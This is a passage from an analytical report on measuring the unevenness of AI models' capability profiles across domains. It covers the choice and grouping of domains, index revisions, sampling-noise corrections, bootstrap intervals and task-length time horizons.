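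| Standard deviation among the six | 16.1 | 18.0 |
| Gap between the two averages | 30 | 55 |
| Standard deviation of all ten | 26.9 | 31.3 |

The spread fell by 59% across the first four domains alone, but rose by 12% across the other six and by 17% across all ten.

These results fit together once they are expressed as variances, which are squared standard deviations. The total variance is the sum of the variance within the groups and the variance between them:

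total variance = w × V₁ + (1 − w) × V₂ + w(1 − w) × d²

Here w is the first group's share of the domains (0.4), V₁ and V₂ are the variances within the two groups, and d is the gap between their averages.

| | Within the groups | Between the groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.4 × 875 + 0.6 × 258.3 = 505 | 0.24 × 30² = 216 | 721 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 325 = 255 | 0.24 × 55² = 726 | 981 |

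The variance within the groups halved, while the variance between them more than tripled. GPT-5 performs fairly evenly across school-like tasks, and most of its unevenness comes from the gap between its performance on those tasks and on everything else.

Part of the narrowing among the first four was unavoidable because scores cannot exceed 100. Four scores that average 90 can have a standard deviation of at most 17.3, which occurs when three are 100 and one is 60.

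The grouping is also open to dispute. GPT-5 scores highest on the first four domains, so no other division into four and six would give it a wider gap. Reasoning may not belong among them, because the battery tests it with unfamiliar problems that schooling should not help with much. If reasoning moves to the other group, the gap grows only from 47 points in GPT-4 to 57 in GPT-5. Variance then rises both between the groups, from 467 to 674, and within them, from 254 to 307. Variance within the groups fell sharply under the first grouping because reasoning was far below the other three school-like domains in GPT-4 (at 0) and had nearly caught up with them in GPT-5 (at 70).

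### Broad domains hide unevenness

Most domain scores are averages of several narrower skills, and averaging removes some of the spread. Suppose each skill's score has one part that it shares with the rest of its domain and another part of its own. Let r be the shared part's proportion of the variance, which is also the correlation between two skills in the same domain. Averaging k skills leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the separate parts by k. The variance of the domain scores is therefore the variance of the skill scores multiplied by

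r + (1 − r)/k

With r = 0.4 and k = 10 skills per domain, the factor is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46. Its square root is 0.68, so the standard deviation of the domain scores is 68% of that of the skill scores. With two skills per domain, it would be 84%. However many skills each domain has, the figure stays above 63%, which is the square root of r.

Suppose one researcher scores a model on 40 narrow skills and finds a standard deviation of 20 points. Another who averages the same skills into four domains of ten should expect a standard deviation of about 13.6 points. Both results are valid, but the difference comes from how the skills were grouped and isn't evidence that the model's abilities have become more even.

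Averaging can also produce a false trend when the number of domains stays the same. If developers concentrate on a few skills in each domain, r might fall from 0.4 to 0.2 while the spread among individual skills doesn't change. The standard deviation of the domain scores would then drop from 68% to 53% of the standard deviation of the skill scores, and the model would seem to have become about a fifth more even.

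Domains with few tests tend to have the most extreme scores, because averaging ten tests removes most of the peculiarities that a single test would leave in the score. The domain with the highest or lowest score in a profile may therefore be the one with the fewest tests.

The way the ten-domain battery divides memory affects how much the spread rises from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval as two domains, and each model scores 0 on one and 40 on the other. Replacing them with a single domain scored at the average, 20, gives a standard deviation of 26.6 for GPT-4 and 28.8 for GPT-5. This change alone reduces the rise from 17% to 9%.

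### Near-duplicate tests act as hidden weights

A standard deviation gives every entry on the list the same weight, so a subject with three entries counts three times. Entering each model's mathematics score three times, as if arithmetic, algebra and calculus were separate domains with identical results, changes the standard deviation to 25.0 for GPT-4 and 32.8 for GPT-5, a rise of 31% instead of 17%.

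A list can cover much less than its number of entries suggests. If k tests have a pairwise correlation of r, they provide roughly as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) uncorrelated tests. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 uncorrelated tests, but together they still have ten times the weight of a domain with a single test.

Published indices have had this problem. The company Artificial Analysis ranks models on an Intelligence Index, which combined seven tests in early 2025, according to its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025). Four of the seven covered mathematics (AIME and MATH-500) or programming (LiveCodeBench and SciCode).

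Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version, which gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. Fixed weights stop a category from gaining influence because it has more tests, but two categories can still depend on the same skill. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in coding, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in science, both require a model to use the command line, and the second makes up 60% of the science score. A model that is poor at this will therefore look weak in both categories.

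The overlap is greater in the company's scores for six professional fields. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists the tests behind each score, weighted by how often a field's real tasks require a given ability. The legal and finance indices share four tests of general office work and reasoning, which make up 55% of the legal index and 60% of the finance index. Legal knowledge makes up 30% of the legal index. A model that scores 30 on legal knowledge and 60 on every other component would get 51 on the legal index and 60 on the finance index, so a 30-point weakness would appear as a 9-point gap. A profile made from these indices would therefore look far too even, although sharing tests makes sense for a law firm choosing a model, since lawyers also do ordinary office work.

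Averaging near-duplicate tests before calculating the spread solves the weighting problem but hides any differences among those tests.

### Where a list of domains can come from

Morris and colleagues compare three ways to choose a list of domains: by cognitive ability, by practical skill, or by how people use models. Each leaves some things out.

Lists of cognitive abilities, such as the one behind the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores, are short and have a theory to justify their categories. Morris and colleagues consider ten to twenty categories manageable, because fewer would hide important peaks and troughs and more would be hard to take in. Their main worry is that human categories draw attention away from skills that people don't have. They also note that nobody has confirmed that a model's cognitive test results predict how well it does practical work. The ten-domain battery deliberately leaves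 out specialised know-how with economic value, and it has no domain for programming, so the profile omits one of the abilities that developers have worked on hardest.

Practical skills, such as writing, coding and dealing with people, are easier for users to interpret, and many benchmarks already fit them. But the list of possible skills is long, and no theory determines how to cut it to a usable length. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has 232 work activities, and ESCO, its European counterpart, has about 14,000 skills. The right choices may also differ between countries and change as schools and employers adapt to AI. A skills list is likely to omit abilities that employers take for granted in people, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

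The third approach weights tasks by how often people give them to models. It suits policymakers interested in present effects, but Morris and colleagues warn that it will lag behind what models can do. It also leaves out much of what models do badly, because people stop asking for it. Suppose a model scores 90 at writing and 30 at reading diagrams, and diagrams make up 1% of its use. The standard deviation is 30 points with equal weights but only 6 with weights based on use. If a successor scores 50 on diagrams and people therefore use it for them 20% of the time, the usage-weighted figure rises to 16, even though the successor is better at the weaker task.

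The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a trial version of another scheme, its AI Capability Indicators, in 2025. More than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. The nine domains are vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (with metacognition), memory (with knowledge and learning), object manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each domain has a five-level scale, with a short description of what AI can do accurately and consistently at each level. According to a summary of the OECD report by the Australian policy library APO, the abilities hardest for AI are near the top of the scales.

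The OECD's last two domains cover physical ability, which both Hendrycks and colleagues and Google DeepMind's framework leave out. A language model without a robot body would presumably score near the bottom of both, so including them would considerably widen the spread of its scores. The OECD has no separate domain for mathematics, programming, hearing or speed, so GPT-5's gains in mathematics and hearing, which were among its largest, would show only to the extent that they affected its scores in broader domains.

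The indicators are also ill-suited to measuring one model's spread. The OECD rates current AI as a whole on each scale, and the best system for language may not be the best for handling objects. The levels describe how hard something is for AI, and level 3 in creativity may not be as advanced as level 3 in vision. The number of domains isn't entirely settled either. Bortolaso's (2025) *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary on a European Union website, lists ten, with consciousness as the tenth.

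A later OECD paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares AI's capabilities in the nine domains with what each occupation requires and calculates the gap. This is a sensible compromise between abilities and practical skills, since a weakness in manipulation matters for a surgeon but hardly at all for a translator. However, it gives a different result for each occupation rather than a single figure for how uneven AI is.

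### When the tests change between generations

Publishers keep replacing tests that have become saturated, and the Intelligence Index went through several revisions in 2026.

| Version | Date | Removed | Added or upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | New tests of practical work, factual recall and reasoning |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench | Harder versions of three tests |
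| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) |
| 4.3 | September | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA (business software), Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, new versions of three tests |

The scores are hard to compare across versions. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 on a slightly updated version 4.1. In October, it ranked the newer Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 on version 5.0. A reader who ignored the version numbers would conclude that Anthropic's models had got worse.

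None of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index in June remained in its original form by October. A comparison of the weights published in June with the list for version 5.0 shows that tests with 54% of the June weight had been dropped, and newer versions had replaced the tests with the other 46%. The subjects have also changed since early 2025. Both mathematics tests from that time are gone, and knowledge work, which had no test of its own then, now has a quarter of the weight.

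These changes distort the spread as well as the level. Suppose a model scores 90 in coding and 60 in knowledge work, and the publisher replaces the coding test with a harder one on which the same model scores 60. The 30-point gap disappears. Publishers tend to replace tests on which the best models already score near the maximum, so each revision is likely to lower those models' strongest scores and make them look more even. The gap can then reopen as models improve on the new test.

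Changing the set of tests can also widen gaps. When version 5.0 came out, the gap between the best model overall and the best one with open weights (parameters that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. This gap is between models rather than within one, and new releases may account for some of the increase.

Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, uses the index's four categories to build model profiles. Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general ability, with a standard deviation of 10.8. Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index mix changes in the tests with changes in the models, and stores them separately. In early November 2026, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total on version 5.0, so that version could not yet support a long comparison.

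The profile also contains an arbitrary conversion. AA-Briefcase, which supplies 60% of the knowledge-work score, produces an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Raschka subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. Simply dividing the rating by 2,500 would make it 60% and raise the knowledge-work score by 6 points. The gap between knowledge work and coding therefore depends partly on which Elo rating is counted as 0%.

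One way to repair a broken series is to link the old and new tests on a scale of ability, as Ho and colleagues did. The blogger datamager did this for four versions of the Intelligence Index, after noticing that its top score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 even though the models had plainly improved. The blogger fixes each model's score permanently and sets the difficulty of new tests to fit the existing scores. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo has 530 points, o1 has 1,200 and the best model at the time of writing has 1,900. The blogger also proposes capping each test at 40% of the measurement, which would limit hidden weights.

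Artificial Analysis now does something similar. It launched a Progress Index alongside version 5.0, and the charts in its *AI Trends* use the index to show progress over time. This works well for tracking the overall level of ability, but a single number can't show the spread. The simplest remedy is to run the older models on the new tests, at least while developers still make those models available.

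### Checks on the choice of domains

Researchers should choose the domains before seeing the results, because there are 848 ways to pick four or more domains out of ten. Across the four school-like domains, the spread falls by 59%. If two of those, mathematics and reading and writing, are kept and the other two are replaced with memory retrieval and speed, the spread triples from 10.9 to 32.7. Either set would seem reasonable in a paper that didn't mention the alternatives.

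A researcher can keep the domains fixed and still replace the tests within them. To do this, the researcher can state in advance when a test will be replaced, and run some of the older models on both the old test and the new one. Because the models are the same, any jump in their scores comes from the change of test.

As a second check, the next table shows the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 using several lists of domains that someone might seriously defend. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list, a comparison with text-only models such as GPT-3 would exclude vision and hearing, and anyone who counts a model's written notes as memory might object to the score of zero for storage.

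| Domains included | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 26.9 | 31.3 | +17% |
| Without speed | 28.3 | 31.6 | +12% |
| Without vision and hearing | 26.0 | 34.4 | +33% |
| Without memory storage | 26.7 | 26.2 | −2% |
| Without either kind of long-term memory | 28.0 | 26.4 | −6% |

Whether the spread rises or falls depends mainly on memory storage. When each of the ten domains is dropped in turn, the spread still rises in nine cases, by between 1.4 points (without mathematics) and 9.6 points (without general knowledge). It falls only without memory storage, where one score is a disputed zero.

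Dropping one domain at a time can miss the influence of a group of related domains, because the rest of the group remains. GPT-5 scored 100 in mathematics and 100 in reading and writing. The spread rises if either domain is dropped alone, but falls from 26.7 to 25.5 if both are dropped. Researchers should therefore also drop whole groups of domains that tend to improve together, and should choose those groups before looking at the scores.

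## Evidence from controlled families of tasks, and sampling noise

If a computer generates the tasks, researchers can vary their properties in a controlled way instead of relying on existing tests. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) did this for strategic reasoning, using a program that writes two-player betting games similar to poker, each with its own rulebook. In one game, the players share an eight-card deck and can peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three.

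Five measurements, or axes, describe each game:

- State space: how many different situations a player can face.
- Temporal contingency: how much the comparison between moves depends on unseen cards and later play.
- Opponent dependence: how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
- Private information: how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
- Precision: how much a slightly wrong move costs.

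Shadarevian and colleagues measured the axes by simulating play between simple programs, so no language model's results affect them. They picked 50 of the 2,000 usable games, choosing ones that differed from one another as much as possible. Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine of them played one another in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September, each facing only three to five opponents. A model's strength in a game is the number of chips it wins, adjusted for the opponents it faced.

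### Local jaggedness

Shadarevian and colleagues use "local jaggedness" to mean sudden jumps in a model's strength between similar games. They calculate it in three steps.

1. Take the model's strength in each game, subtract its average over all 50 games, and divide by the standard deviation of the game's payoffs under random play. The division puts games with different stakes on one scale.

2. Leave out one game, fit a smooth surface to the model's results in the other 49 across the five axes, and use it to predict the missing result. Repeat this for every game.

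3. Calculate the variance of the prediction errors, subtract the average squared standard error of the game results, and take the square root. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the local jaggedness is zero.

A model that does steadily worse as games become more complex has uneven results but low local jaggedness, because the surface predicts the decline.

| Model | Tournament | Strength (chips per game) | Local jaggedness (95% interval) |
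|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | April | −2.56 | 0.35 (0.27–0.42) |
| Qwen 3.5 | April | −0.55 | 0.17 (0.13–0.21) |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 0.64 | 0.12 (0.05–0.17) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | April | −0.47 | 0.12 (0.09–0.14) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.72 | 0.11 (0.00–0.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April | 0.45 | 0.10 (0.03–0.15) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 0.63 | 0.09 (0.00–0.18) |
| Gemma 4 31B | April | 0.05 | 0.08 (0.03–0.11) |
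| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April | 0.63 | 0.08 (0.03–0.10) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April | 0.16 | 0.05 (0.00–0.09) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | April | −0.14 | 0.05 (0.00–0.08) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.45 | 0.00 (0.00–0.08) |

Only the first two places are secure. Shadarevian and colleagues split each game's deals into random halves and ranked the nine April models on each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order, and Llama came first and Qwen second in both. The method cannot resolve differences below about 0.1, and among the other ten models, only the largest differences involving Fable 5.1 are big enough to resolve.

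Tests on artificial data also suggest caution. When a model's strength had random jumps of size 0.20, the method correctly gave 0.20. But when strength followed a smooth curve along the time axis, with no jumps, it still gave 0.11. The values for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra are no higher than one would expect from such a curve.

Llama's high value may partly reflect how weak it is. A model far below the others loses most heavily in the games that most reward skill. If the five axes don't fully capture how much a game rewards skill, Llama's results will appear to jump.

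The data show no difference in local jaggedness between the April and September models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 0.11. The three September models average 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the April models other than Llama and Qwen. Most of the September results for individual games come from a single opponent, so they are noisy. Fable 5.1 scored 0.00 because the estimated noise was at least as large as the variance of its prediction errors. Its true local jaggedness could be as high as 0.08.

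### From betting games to broad domains

Local jaggedness is close to the unevenness in Gans's model, where an AI does well on some tasks and badly on nearby ones in the same domain. It doesn't measure the gap between a model's abilities in broad domains such as mathematics and vision. A model could have very consistent results in betting games and still be unable to read a clock, or play those games erratically and be about equally good in every broad domain.

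Even within strategy games, results from one family may not carry over to another. Shadarevian and colleagues built six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The overall ranking of ten models in these games had a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking in the betting games, so overall ability carried over well, but individual profiles were less regular. Fable 5.1, which had the lowest local jaggedness, came first in the board game and eighth in one of the card games, though some of that difference is probably chance.

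The strengths are also relative. Those of the twelve models add up to zero in every game, so a weakness shared by all the models doesn't show up, as with residuals from the Epoch index. Shadarevian and colleagues partly address this by comparing the models' moves with perfect play in games small enough to solve. GPT-6 Astra chose a move with no expected loss 99.1% of the time, and at least 98.6% of the time in each of the easiest, middle and hardest thirds of these games. That leaves almost no room for unevenness across the solved games, but most of the hardest games overall are too large to solve.

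### General and scientific creativity

Another study, *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026), kept the task the same and varied the subject. It introduced 155 open-ended questions in physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, nanoscience and environmental science. One question asks for an experiment that could detect a new fundamental force. The model proposes one idea after another until an idea is incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Its score is the number of valid ideas, with no upper limit. AidanBench, an existing test, applies the same procedure to general questions.

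GPT-4o produced about 11 valid ideas per scientific question and o3 about 25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 19 without extended reasoning and 32 to 36 with it. Across 30 versions and settings of about 20 models, general and scientific creativity correlated at 0.76, and models produced about 0.48 scientific ideas for every general one. The two abilities therefore largely rise together, but the pattern differs between developers. OpenAI's models improved strongly on general questions and levelled off on scientific ones, while Anthropic's did better on scientific questions than expected from their general scores.

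The correlation probably overstates how closely the abilities are linked, partly because the two tests share a format. The sample also runs from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to the leading systems of 2025, and such a wide range raises the correlation, as it does between Epoch AI's benchmarks. *Evaluating LLMs’ Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), which tested over 40 models with single-keyword prompts, found that general intelligence scores poorly predicted scientific idea generation.

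Some creative abilities even move in opposite directions. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) found that models with higher MMLU-Pro scores tended to do better on one creative-writing test (a correlation of 0.87) but to give less varied answers when they got the same prompt repeatedly (−0.59). When asked 40 times for ten nouns as different from each other as possible, GPT-5.4 included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

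Mathur and colleagues also report that stronger models vary more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and few on others. Their stopping rule could produce much of this variation by chance. If each of a model's new ideas had the same chance of rejection on every question, the standard deviation of the number of valid ideas would be slightly larger than the average. It would be 11.5 for a model that averages 11 ideas and 36.5 for one that averages 36. The stronger model would look about three times as uneven, even though no question was harder than another for either model.

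Chance also affects the profiles by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and worse in nanoscience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. These reported strengths may be real, but they are in the two fields with the fewest questions on the list. Condensed matter has seven and neuroscience has five, compared with roughly 30 each for nanoscience and fundamental physics. If a model's scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 20 ideas, its average would have a standard error of about 9 ideas with five questions and under 4 with 30.

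### How noise imitates narrowing

The same problem affects ordinary tests, where each domain score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Chance variation is therefore largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

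Suppose a model is equally good in every domain, and each domain has 100 questions. Chance alone would still produce the following standard deviations across its measured domain scores.

| Score in every domain | Spread from noise, in points | Spread from noise, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 |

If this model scored 50% and its equally even successor scored 95%, the measured spread would fall by more than half, from about 5 points to 2.2. This false narrowing adds to the ceiling effect, which compresses real differences. Converting the scores to logits corrects the compression but makes the noise larger at 95% than at 50%, so the successor would seem more than twice as uneven as the first model.

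### Subtracting the noise

Chance errors in different domains are usually independent of one another and of the model's real strengths, so on average their variance adds to the true variance:

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The equation is exact on average if the observed variance is calculated with the number of domains minus one as the divisor. Subtracting the last term from the observed variance gives an estimate of the true variance, and the square root of that estimate is the corrected spread. The same correction applies to local jaggedness.

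Correcting for sampling noise can greatly reduce the measured unevenness. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much the models' relative strengths changed from game to game, after removing each model's overall strength. The observed variance was 0.48, but almost half of it (0.22) was noise, even with more than 40,000 matches. Subtracting the noise left a variance of 0.26.

Sampling noise matters less for GPT-4o's scores in 25 MMLU subjects, which average about 89% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Each subject has at least 100 questions, so the noise variance is at most about 9.6. Subtracting that maximum from the observed variance of 53.3 leaves 43.7, which lowers the standard deviation only to 6.6 points.

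The correction works only if the standard errors are right. Many tests include several related questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages, and these provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, which made the noise variance about nine times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true noise variance roughly three to six times the reported one. Any noise the correction misses appears in the result as unevenness.

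Asking a model each question several times reduces the noise from its varying answers, but not the noise from which questions happen to be on the test. In Miller's example, where the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, six answers per question reduce the noise variance by five ninths, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

### An interval for the change between generations

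A corrected spread is still an estimate, so a claim that the spread has narrowed needs an uncertainty interval for the change. This invented example has ten domains with 100 questions each.

| | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 90% |
| Observed standard deviation | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Observed variance | 64.0 | 42.3 |
| Noise variance | about 25 | about 9 |
| Corrected variance | 39.0 | 33.3 |
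| Corrected standard deviation | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The observed spread fell by 19%, but the corrected spread fell by only 8%, or about half a point. If the two models' errors are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 3.8, so we cannot tell from these data whether the successor is more or less even. With 1,000 questions per domain and the same corrected spreads, the interval would still include zero, running from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 0.7.

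With question-by-question results, a researcher can calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the test from its own questions.

1. In each domain, draw as many questions as the test contains, allowing repeats. Keep related questions together, and use the same draw for both models.

2. Calculate each model's variance across domains and subtract the noise variance twice. The original scores already contain noise, and the redraw adds it again.

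3. Take the square roots, counting negative values as zero, and record the difference between the two models.

4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Using the same questions for both models often narrows the interval around the difference between them, because an unusually easy set of questions in one domain raises both scores. This narrower interval can't be calculated from published averages alone, because it requires question-level results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating intervals from such results, notes that evaluation papers have largely reported scores without error bars.

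This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Shadarevian and colleagues also resample the games, which is reasonable because a generator could supply many more like them. Broad domains such as mathematics and vision are not sampled from a larger set in this way, so no interval of this kind can account for how the result would change if different domains had been chosen.

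## Evidence from task length and from the dates of human-level scores

An hour is the same length in every domain, whereas a percentage point or a human standard deviation can mean different things in different domains. Some researchers therefore measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. Others record the date when models first matched people on each benchmark, so a weak domain has a late date or none.

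### How the time horizon works

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to find a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a falling curve to its successes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

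log odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes, α is the model's strength, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The model has even odds where the right-hand side is zero, so its horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 3.5 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. An 80% chance requires log odds of 1.39, which this model reaches only on tasks of 19 minutes or less. Two domains can therefore be compared only at the same level of reliability.

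Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's time horizon on METR's software tasks at about 4 minutes, and METR puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. These figures measure task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR's time-horizon series is one of the few that include GPT-3. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR carried over its older estimate for GPT-3 instead of testing the model again on the newer set of tasks. The series also covers only software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it gives one estimate for GPT-3, with no estimates of its other abilities for comparison.

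Even within these fields, a single horizon doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about 50% at that length is mostly an average of consistent successes and consistent failures on different tasks.

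### Horizons in other domains

In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Computer use was an early example of a short horizon. OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks in which a model operates ordinary desktop and web applications. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why AI had automated so little work, reports that people solve about 73% of these tasks and take a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time solved a little over 40%. The systems' horizon on these tasks was therefore probably below two minutes. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of 59 minutes on METR's software tasks in March 2025, so the gap was at least about thirtyfold. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* also gives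 an example of a long horizon: models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

These comparisons are rough because the best systems in the two domains may have been different models, and the human completion times came from different groups of people. METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average, whereas OSWorld's times came from computer science students. If the people in one domain were half as fast, every model's horizon there would double. A difference in human speed could therefore explain a twofold gap between domains, but it is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold one.

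The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a separate series for cybersecurity, based on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon as its main measure and reports 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

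| Domain | Period | Reliability | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, METR | 2019–2025 | 50% | 7 months |
| Software, METR's data analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | Up to that date | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

The software horizon would grow 7.2-fold in a year at a doubling time of 4.2 months, and the cybersecurity horizon 5.9-fold at 4.7 months. The ratio of the software horizon to the cybersecurity horizon would therefore rise by a factor of about 1.2 a year. With the November estimate of 8 months for cybersecurity, that factor would have been 2.6. AISI found that leaving out any one model could move its February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure. The two series therefore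 provide no good evidence that the ratio between these domains is changing. They also overlap, since METR's software tasks include some cybersecurity.

### What equal doubling times imply

If two domains have the same doubling time, the ratio between their horizons stays constant while the gap in hours grows. In an invented example, a model starts with a horizon of 2 hours in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months.

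| Time | Software | Computer use | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 hours | 2 minutes | 1 hour 58 minutes | 60 |
| After one year | 16 hours | 16 minutes | 15 hours 44 minutes | 60 |
| After two years | 128 hours | 2 hours 8 minutes | 125 hours 52 minutes | 60 |

The gap in hours can keep growing even while the weaker domain is catching up, as in the earlier conversion of index points into hours. If task length doubled every three months for computer use and still doubled every four for software, the ratio of software to computer use would halve each year. Computer use would draw level after 5.9 years, but the gap in hours would grow for the first five and a half years.

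The same abilities can also produce a narrowing gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the horizon, which has no upper limit, is a transformation of an error rate that cannot fall below zero. Suppose a task has n independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, and one mistake ruins the task. The model succeeds half the time when (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.5, so n is about 0.69/ε, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

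| | Earlier model: domain A | Earlier model: domain B | Later model: domain A | Later model: domain B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done correctly | 99% | 98% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Horizon in steps | 69 | 34 | 693 | 346 |

The gap between the domains shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1 when measured by the share of steps done correctly, but grows from 35 steps to 347 when measured by how many steps the model can complete in a row. In both generations, the model makes twice as many mistakes in domain B as in domain A.

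Ratios also have a weakness, because the doubling time depends on the slope β as well as on progress. Doubling the horizon raises success on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 62% if β is 0.5, but only to 52.5% if β is 0.1. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), based on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market, notes that an almost flat curve can imply an extremely short doubling time with virtually no extra automation. It reports doubling times of 2.4 and 1.6 months in two of its calculations, but its main measure of progress is the change in success rates, which rose at a similar pace for short and long tasks.

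This affects comparisons between domains. If a model's log odds of success on any given task rise by 1 a year in two domains, and β is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second, the horizon doubles every six months in the first and every three months in the second. The second domain seems to be improving twice as fast, although the log odds have risen equally in both.

Each doubling also doesn't necessarily represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did. It is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though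 both are tenfold increases.

Suppose a model has horizons of 3 and 30 minutes in two domains, and its successor has horizons of 30 minutes and 5 hours. The ratio between the domains is ten for both models. But if both domains followed the curve that Nguyen and Fithian found for software, the two abilities would be much further apart in the successor. Other domains may have differently shaped curves, and each would need its own analysis.

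### Suites that are too short for the newest models

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but any set of tasks can only measure horizons up to a certain length, and the newest models have reached that limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it doesn't include the models of late 2026.

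Such suites had few long tasks even earlier. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks with human times between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons during 2025. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If β is 0.5, an error of that size changes the estimated horizon by about a factor of two. Fitting the full curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the error, but only if the curve has the right shape.

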